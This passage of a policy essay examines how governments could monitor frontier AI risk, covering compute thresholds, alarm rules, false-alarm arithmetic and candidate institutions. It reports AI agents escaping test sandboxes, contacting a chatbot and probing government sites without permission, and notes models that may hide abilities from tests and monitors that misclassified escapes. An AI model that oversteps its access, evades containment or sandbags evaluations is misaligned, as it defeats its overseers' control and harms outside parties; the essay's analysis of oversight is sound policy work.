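Employees can reveal what a company knew and when it knew it. METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate this. California's act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised yearly figures on their reports. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists whistleblower protection as a key difference between California's law and New York's. The EU's AI Office has set up an online tool for whistleblowers.

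California's protection does not cover contractors, whom the legislature removed from the bill. An outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four models reached the internet, so some of the people best placed to notice the mistake may have had no protection under the act.

Tips are too irregular to serve as a monitor's main source. A year without any could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed or that employees were afraid for their jobs. Tips mostly help a regulator decide where to look, which is of limited use if the regulator cannot investigate. LawAI proposes giving California's Office of Emergency Services the power to demand records and testimony and to examine the systems involved.

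### Chips and large training runs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a large building, and these are hard to hide. The H100, a widely used chip from Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that speed in training. A run that reaches California's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore need:

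10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts. The largest AI data centres are designed for a gigawatt or more, so such a run could fit into a small part of one. Satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. American satellite images of the Krasnoyarsk radar likewise did not show what it was for.

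A monitor would learn more from the companies' records. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US government, along with their largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU still requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10^25 operations, or after they learn that it will.

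Missing records can leave it unclear whether a law applies. California's reporting duty covers only models above a certain threshold, and LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was above it. If it was below, California's law would not have required the developer to report what the model did, however serious.

For other countries, chip records give at best a rough idea of how much training is possible. Export licences show legal sales of advanced chips to China, for example, but miss smuggled chips, Chinese-made ones and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 AI supercomputers and estimates that they account for only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

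Testing published models is more informative. Several Chinese developers release their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same evaluations on them as on American models. But the tests happen after release and don't cover models that a company keeps private.

### Secrecy and access

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Training details are valuable to competitors. A full account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help an attacker, and a government office that stored many such accounts would attract hackers. Records of use contain private conversations about people's health, work and families.

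These arguments weigh more against publication than against reporting to a regulator. California's act exempts incident reports from public-records requests. It also lets companies cut trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they describe the kind of information removed, give a reason and keep the full version for five years. The Office of Financial Research already collects confidential data from financial firms under similar rules.

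Protecting customers' privacy requires more care, because they never agreed to let a government read their conversations. In 2024, Anthropic built a tool called Clio that groups conversations by topic and removes identifying details before its staff read the summaries. A monitor could often use similar summaries and request individual conversations only when investigating a particular incident. It would still have to trust the company's software to sort conversations correctly, or test the software itself.

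Reporting also takes time, and too many trivial reports could bury the important ones. California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope of SB 53 by saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, but SB 53 does not cover a break-in by 700 agents, so it could be expanded considerably before it produced too many reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a quick notice for urgent cases and periodic reports for the rest.

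The industry is less hostile to reporting than it was. OpenAI's leaders opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company said in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI has also called for common global standards for incident reporting, which would spare it from meeting several sets of rules and hold its competitors to the same standards.

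Companies could also benefit from each other's reports. California may currently share an incident report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI wants the state to be able to send those developers confidential alerts. If the partner that built Anthropic's faulty tests also worked for other companies, those companies would have wanted to know about the mistake the same day.

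## When should a measurement become a warning?

A monitor with good data still needs a rule for when to warn people. Asteroid trackers, WHO and the CTBTO use different kinds of rules, which fail in different ways.

### A number, a committee or raw data

Asteroid trackers send a warning whenever the chance of an impact passes 1%. Because the threshold is fixed, sending a warning doesn't depend on someone having the courage to do it. In January 2025 officials sent one about 2024 YR4 even though they expected the probability to fall again. But a threshold works only if people trust the calculation behind it, and it leaves out everything except the quantity being measured. The 1% rule covers both an 11-metre rock, which would mostly break up in the air, and one that could destroy a country.

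WHO's director-general relies on judgment instead, normally with a committee's advice. Judgment suits outbreaks because fifty cases can be trivial for one disease and alarming for another. But it makes the timing of declarations unpredictable, as the slow Ebola declaration of 2019 and the fast one of 2026 showed.

The CTBTO sends its data to governments, which decide for themselves whether a nuclear test took place. Rival states can accept this because no international official can accuse them of cheating. The drawback is that nobody has the authority to settle a dispute, as the argument over alleged Chinese nuclear tests at Lop Nor showed.

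None of these designs would suit AI unchanged. No measurement of a model is as closely linked to harm as an asteroid's orbit is. A committee may need days to meet, while an AI agent can break into a company's network in hours. Raw data are useful only to governments with staff who can interpret them.

### Thresholds of computing power

The EU's extra duties for the most powerful models start at 10^25 training operations, and California's start at 10^26. These thresholds work more like the 140-metre size that Congress set for NASA's asteroid survey than like the 1% rule. They pick out the models worth examining, but crossing one is weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

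A computing threshold like this also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. Three years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, an equally capable one would need only 1.25 × 10^25. The newer model would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but it would then cover more models that are harmless.

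OpenAI has two sets of rules for this reason. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is tied to the compute thresholds in law, while its older *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on them.

### Thresholds of capability

Companies mostly set their own thresholds by what a model can do. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, trace this idea to Anthropic's first policy of September 2023 and to Holden Karnofsky, who called such promises "if-then commitments". Karnofsky argued that people can agree on such a rule without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind.

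OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the higher level, Critical, for cyberattacks. Although OpenAI called its evidence preliminary, it moved Astra to its strictest security and began monitoring all of the model's work with tools. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold.

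The weakness is that the company runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the rule. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. WHO has a similar arrangement, but its director-general doesn't have a product that a warning could delay.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company's pause does little for safety if its rivals carry on. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually without ever crossing a line that sets off an alarm.

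### Who checks the thresholds

Outsiders do some checking but have little power. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking such a promise may be illegal. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has offered outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

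*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, by contrast, a government agency commonly defines the acceptable risk, the company has to prove that it stays within it, and inspectors check that it does. For example, American nuclear operators must show that each reactor's chance of severe core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year. At that limit, a hundred reactors would average about one severely damaged core a century.

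Nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers, and its approach may be easier to copy. An operator submits a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonable, and the regulator judges it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and it had no regulator to submit them to.

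### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI wrote a new alarm rule that August, after the attack on Hugging Face. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

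On 20 September, a research model that was trying to identify the author of a blog post contacted a public chatbot, although it had no permission to use the internet. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a staff member was investigating three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm, five times the limit in the August rule.

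The model had sent the chatbot about twenty questions and obtained almost no information. OpenAI still suspended training, evaluations and other work with tools for its most capable models, because the incident had exposed a gap in their confinement. A review of the logs also found that the monitor had underrated some earlier escapes, sometimes classifying an attempt to get online as a failure when the model had reached an outside service but got nothing useful from it.

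It is less clear who ordered the wider pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, does not name who made the decision. In August, OpenAI had said it was still working on clearer rules for "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

The public learned of the escape on Friday 25 September, five days after it happened. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had warned the federal agencies involved in earlier incidents that summer. It is uncertain whether the company warned any government about this escape before publishing. State law probably did not require a report, because California had already decided that the far more serious Hugging Face attack did not meet its reporting threshold.

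OpenAI also decided by itself when to resume training. It used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of the test environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A government that relied on public statements would have learned of it three weeks late.

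The incident led OpenAI to abandon the training run involved and plan a new one. By November, the company could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But the alarm system had worked almost entirely inside the company that caused the problem.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose 1 frontier model in 50 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or 15.5%, would be dangerous.

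The general formula is:

P = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

P is the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, p is the share of all models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and f is the share of safe models that it flags.

A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those of the first. The monitor must also choose whether to raise the alarm when both tests flag a model or when either does:

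| Rule for an alarm | Models flagged per 1,000 | Share of these that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 116 | 15.5% | 2 |
| Both tests agree | 26 | 62% | 3.8 |
| Either test | 206 | 9.6% | 0.2 |

If both tests have to agree, most alarms are real, but the monitor misses nearly twice as many dangerous models.

AI tests are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms because their questions are similar. The share of models flagged by both tests that are dangerous then drops from 62% to 25%. Both tests can also miss the same danger, since a model that recognises one test and hides an ability may well recognise the next. A useful second test would therefore come from different people using a different method.

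The result also depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If 1 in 500 models is dangerous instead of 1 in 50, a model flagged by one test has a less than 2% chance of being dangerous. If 1 in 5 is dangerous, the chance is 69%.

### The costs of false alarms and of silence

A false alarm about AI can be expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it estimates that monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Repeated false alarms, like those from BioWatch, can also lead people to ignore later warnings.

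A response that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth making when P × L is greater than C. After one flag, with P at 15.5%, the loss has to be at least 6.4 times the cost of the response, and after two independent flags, at least 1.6 times.

The first response to a flag should be limited, even though L is so large for a catastrophe that this arithmetic seems to justify a long pause every time. If every flag led to a long pause, developers would have a strong reason to make their tests less sensitive or to run fewer of them. Stopping one training run for a few hours disrupts little, so it makes sense for OpenAI's staff to stop it unless they can prove the alarm false, but stopping a whole company's research needs better evidence.

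Failing to warn also does harm, mainly to outsiders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so for three months they had no reason to look for the weakness. OpenAI also did not disclose that agents had written to a long-dormant German software wiki. It acknowledged the omission only after researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

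### Graded alerts and emergency plans

A monitoring institution with several alert levels can issue early warnings without demanding a drastic response. Some pieces of such a system already exist. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI providers that define four levels of severity. The guidelines follow China's general approach to disasters, which has four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

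Zhang and colleagues argue that China's existing rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic abilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. For the warning phase, they suggest that companies renting out computing power should look for signs of an AI copying itself. For the response phase, they propose suspending access to a dangerous model, including within the developer's own company. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse similar emergencies.

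A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, comes closer to an alert scale. It has yellow lines, which call for more oversight and protection, and red lines, which can trigger limits on further development or release. The EU's code of practice requires developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their own models will pass it, which gives governments time to prepare.

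*Deployment corrections* (2023) explored contingency plans for when checks before release fail and a dangerous model is already in use. These plans work best while the developer still controls access, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

A workable scale might combine these pieces roughly as follows:

| Level | Trigger | Who must hear | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
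| Watch | One test flags a dangerous ability | The developer's safety staff and the monitor | Arrange a second test by a different method |
| Warning | Independent tests agree, or a model escapes without serious harm | The regulator, other developers with the same weakness and anyone affected | Delay release, restrict internal use and check for similar failures |
| Emergency | Serious harm is under way, or a model passes a red line without adequate safeguards | The regulator and emergency services in every affected country | Stop the model, and restart it only after outsiders have reviewed the evidence |

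Each level would also need a rule for cancelling the alert, as asteroid warnings have. The escape on 20 September would have counted as a warning on this scale. The regulator would have heard about it, OpenAI would have had to restrict the model's internal use, and other developers with the same weakness would have had to check their systems.

The last two columns are the hardest to put into practice, because a warning has to oblige someone to act. China showed one way to do this in early 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. Officials warned that it could delete important data, and central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, which had to comply.

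The US government has a process for reviewing new AI models, but in August it was voluntary and its details were unpublished, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" on AI.

The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to order a model off the EU market (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). But the model that escaped on 20 September was not on any market, so such an order would not have stopped the run.

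## Which institution could house AI risk monitoring?

An alert scale needs somebody outside the companies who receives test results and has the standing to raise an alarm. Several governments have offices that could take on this role. Britain's office is the best-funded tester but cannot force a company to hand over a model. The European Union's office has legal powers but less testing experience. The American office is in the same country as most leading developers, and it stopped publishing its findings in June 2026.

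### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". It tests models that companies agree to share. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The nuclear test network costs about fourteen times as much as CAISSI.

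CAISI's directors have not stayed long. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Gizmodo names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre was still likely to test models for other agencies. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

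Control of the centre has also shifted. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that in about April the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

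All this was possible partly because no statute protects the centre. In June a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The British and European offices

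Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up in 2023 and has more than 100 technical staff. It tests the most powerful models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even if spread over four years, that would add about $40 million a year, four times the American centre's budget.

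AISI also has unusually direct access to the government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Such letters are a promising channel for warnings, but this one does not establish a rule about when to send them.

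*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. This is probably partly because it needs the goodwill of the companies that new laws would bind. If a company withdrew a model, the institute could complain but could not force the company to bring it back.

The European Commission's AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. It had about 125 staff in 2025, though only one of its units dealt mainly with safety. The AI Act also gives it something close to an alarm rule. A panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, and the Commission can then use its powers. The experts must judge what counts as a concrete risk, so the alert resembles WHO's emergency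 declarations more than the 1% rule for asteroids.

### Panels, networks and nonprofits

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety institutes, and Britain now coordinates it. Its members have run the same tests on the same models to find out why their results differ. The network has no legal right to access models, no laboratory of its own and no Chinese member.

Two other bodies assess evidence that others collect. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, and AISI provides its secretariat. The other is the scientific panel that the United Nations created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish a report every year. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the panel does not cover military uses of AI. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and only two countries, including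 the United States, voted against.

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, gets most of its funding from donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It therefore doesn't depend on their fees, but a company can still decide what METR can examine and for how long.

| Body | Mandate without an end date | Recurring budget | Continuous data collection | Written alarm rule |
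|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | No statute | Yes, about $10 million a year | Yes, on models that companies share | None published |
| UK AISI | No statute | Yes, about $80 million a year before the new money | Yes, on models that companies share | None published |
| EU AI Office | Yes, in the AI Act | Yes, from the EU budget | Partly, from company reports and its own requests | Partly, through expert alerts |
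| Network of institutes | No | No | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No | Only through its hosts | No | No |
| UN panel | Yes, by UN resolution | Partly | No | No |
| METR | Yes, by its own choice | No, it relies on donations | Yes, where companies allow it | None that binds anyone |

The EU AI Office comes closest to passing all four tests. The British institute is probably better at evaluating AI models, a skill the four tests do not measure.

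### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

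The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

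These promises would put more people inside the companies to collect the safety data that any outside monitor would need. But the promises are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline, and each company's standards are internal. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke as if the companies had now accepted responsibility for safety.

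The government's own part is mostly assessment. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force could complete that report without setting up a permanent monitor.

The rules for testing new models are also hard to examine. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later withheld key documents from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a public-records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy about test questions makes sense, but unless outsiders know who must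 be told about a failed test, they can't notice when officials don't report it.

### When the host has other aims

NASA's science directorate gave its asteroid trackers lower priority than exploration. An AI monitor would have a harder time, because its findings could damage the industry or programme that its host wants to succeed.

Nuclear power is the best-known precedent for separating safety regulation from promotion. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian reactors and regulate their safety, while it also designed and tested bombs. It understated how far away instruments had detected its 1957 underground test. Critics came to think that no agency could both promote and regulate nuclear power well, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety to a separate regulator. The government made a similar split after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig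 exploded in 2010, because one agency had been both collecting revenue from offshore drilling and policing its safety.

Having one agency both promote an industry and oversee its safety doesn't always end badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, and flying became much safer in those decades. But airlines lose passengers after a crash, and nobody can hide one. An AI company can keep quiet about an escaped agent for months, as OpenAI did in the case of the Australian Medicare website, so the goals of promoting AI and keeping it safe are less likely to align.

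All the main candidates have this problem to some degree. The Commerce Department exists to help American business. The EU's AI Office also helps European companies develop and use AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents protection from threats as part of a package to grow British AI firms.

A security agency would bring staff with clearances, intelligence about foreign models and quick access to the head of government. ABC News reports that defenders of the American centre's move towards the White House similarly argue that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics of the move, it reports, fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has changed a result.

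Selective publication is a more immediate danger. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons are useful to other countries too. But a host that sees AI as a contest between nations will find it easier to publish a rival's weaknesses than its own country's. Foreign governments would then discount even its accurate reports.

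Monitoring funded by a security agency can still produce open data. The Pentagon paid for the seismic stations of the 1960s, and earth scientists around the world used their records. Sharing those records revealed little about the Pentagon because the stations mostly recorded earthquakes and other countries' nuclear tests. An American AI monitor would mostly record American companies, so sharing its data would reveal more about the United States.

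The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is one model for keeping a monitor independent. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in 1974 because an investigator may have to criticise that department's rules. The board cannot make rules itself, so it has none to defend, and it publishes its findings. This protection has limits, as President Trump's dismissal of the board's vice-chair in May 2025 showed. Still, a separate agency is harder to silence than a centre whose managers can change its reporting line informally. The Office of Financial Research had strong legal powers and its own levy, but the Treasury, its parent department, could still shrink it.

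### Five possible designs

| Design | Who supplies the data | Who could block publication | Could China and the US both take part? | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger national institute | Companies | The host department or head of government | Each could run its own | Months, or a year or more if it needs a law |
| National laboratories with a shared hub | National institutes | Each government, for its own data | Possibly, if the hub handles no secrets | About a year |
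| Treaty body | Governments, about companies on their territory | Member states | Only if both join | Many years |
| Expert group before a treaty | Governments and volunteers, starting with public models | Any participant, if it works by consensus | Yes, more easily than in the other joint designs | Months |
| Industry or auditors | Companies | The company that pays | Only in separate systems | December 2026, under the accord |

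The dates are estimates. They assume that somebody wants the design and has money for it.

### A stronger national institute

A national institute could get the evidence most directly, at least in the United States, where a law could require most of the leading developers to cooperate. A British law would depend on these companies wanting to do business in Britain. The most useful changes would be to give the institute access to models before release and during internal use, and to give its head the right to publish without permission.

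Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber security agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, has proposed a faster option in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a weekly council of intelligence and security officials and technical leaders from AI companies. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese and openly released models, and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against, the gaps and the steps to take. One senior White House official would have to decide what to do next, and could order more tests or an emergency response.

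The weekly timetable suits AI, where an evaluation can be out of date within months. Making one official answerable for a decision would also help with the problem in Canada, where analysts had a signal but managers did not know what alerts were for. Easterly argues that her agency used a similar arrangement to get fierce competitors to share threat information, though she admits it was imperfect.

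Easterly says her proposal needs no new agency or statute. That would make it quick to set up, but its main weakness is that this administration or the next could cancel it just as quickly. President Biden created a Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, with members from government and industry. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all of them while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers had also objected to the White House's "ad-hoc" approach to AI before Easterly wrote. The public and foreign governments would also be unable to check a classified assessment written partly by the companies under discussion.

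### National laboratories with a shared hub

The influenza network shows how such a system could work. Governments mostly fund its national laboratories, and a hub sets common methods and a timetable. For AI, each country's institute would run agreed tests, and the hub would compare the results. If one institute stopped reporting, as the American centre has, the others could still test released models. They would need American companies' permission to test models before release, and the US government might discourage those companies from giving it.

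In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed building the hub around evaluators instead of governments. They named six outside evaluators of frontier risks, without claiming the list was complete, and described several problems with leaving evaluators uncoordinated. There were too few kinds of evaluator, too much work on some risks and too little on others, and barriers to sharing what they learned. Competition among evaluators could also drive standards down, for example if companies preferred those who were easiest to satisfy.

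Their consortium would bring developers and evaluators together. It would decide which tests matter most, pass them to accredited evaluators and coordinate a response when a test finds something dangerous. They also argue that it would simplify communication. With six developers, six evaluators and ten regulators, direct contact between every pair from different groups takes 6 × 6 + 6 × 10 + 6 × 10 = 156 links. Connecting everyone through a hub takes only 22, but the hub would be a single point of failure.

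In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers do most of the capability testing themselves and that outside parties concentrate on effects on society. A developer knows its model best and can test it during training. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this division would help laboratories avoid responsibility for misuse, and they want outside tests of a model's abilities as well. Their own design has a related weakness, because the companies being tested would belong to the body that chooses the tests. Its rules would have to keep them out of that decision.

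### A treaty body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's regulator enforced minimum standards. Member countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified places and could stop exporting advanced chips to those places. The model comes from aviation and shipping, where international bodies set standards and national authorities apply them.

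Under this arrangement, national regulators would inspect AI companies' laboratories, so international inspectors would not need to enter them as nuclear inspectors enter reactors. Trager and colleagues warn that states might otherwise use a monitoring body to gain access to the technology inside. But the organisation would then rely mainly on governments for information about their own AI companies. A government that was hiding something, or had not inspected its companies, would send reassuring reports. The plan also excludes military AI.

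Enforcement would be hard to start because the threat of losing market access gives a country a strong reason to join only after most large economies have. If the United States stayed out, the first members would have to block products made with American AI, which would probably hurt them more than it hurt the United States. The same goes for China and its exports. Customs officers would also have to find out which goods had AI somewhere in their supply chain, and in a few years that may be nearly all of them.

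Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, possibly starting with a small group. Three years later, no such organisation exists. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, so two rival bodies now seem about as plausible as a single shared one.

### An expert group before any treaty

Scientists could start developing monitoring methods now, as seismologists did twenty years before the test-ban treaty. The seismologists practised on natural earthquakes, which embarrassed no government. Openly released AI models could serve the same purpose, because testing them would not require companies to reveal secrets or governments to admit anything. Laboratories in Beijing, London and Washington could download the same Chinese or American model, run the same tests and measure how much their scores differ because they gave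 it different instructions, tools or numbers of attempts.

Such a group is the most likely place for Chinese and American specialists to work together. In February 2025, China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the Western institutes. The American government's vote against the UN panel suggests that the group would do better outside the United Nations, or at least with a narrow technical task. If it worked by consensus, as the disarmament conference in Geneva does, either side could hold up a report, so members would need the right to publish their own measurements.

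Seismology is an imperfect comparison because a hard test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack, whereas a better seismometer does not help anyone build a bomb. The group would therefore have to begin with safer topics, such as how to score tests, describe incidents and report uncertainty. It would learn little from public models about the unreleased ones that caused much of the trouble in 2026. It could only prepare a method for studying those and wait for access.

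### Industry and auditors

An industry system is already under way because of the accord, and its auditors could see more than almost any government office can today. One objection is that each company will hire its own auditors, who may not get the next contract if they find too much.

Unusually good evidence about this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about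 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, since nobody can easily repeat an audit to learn the true figure, and only a few organisations are qualified to do one. The first two changes could still work for AI. A regulator could choose the auditor and pay it from a fund that all the companies pay into.

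Companies can also police each other when an accident at one harms the others. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium, so managers take it seriously. However, the ratings are confidential, and a government regulator with its own inspectors backs the institute. The accord has no such backing, and Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer do not belong to it.

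## What would make governments start paying and keep paying?

A national AI monitor might cost about $130 million a year, close to what the network that monitors nuclear tests costs. Rich governments can easily afford that, but it is harder to persuade them to start paying and to keep paying through years when nothing terrible happens.

### A rough yearly budget

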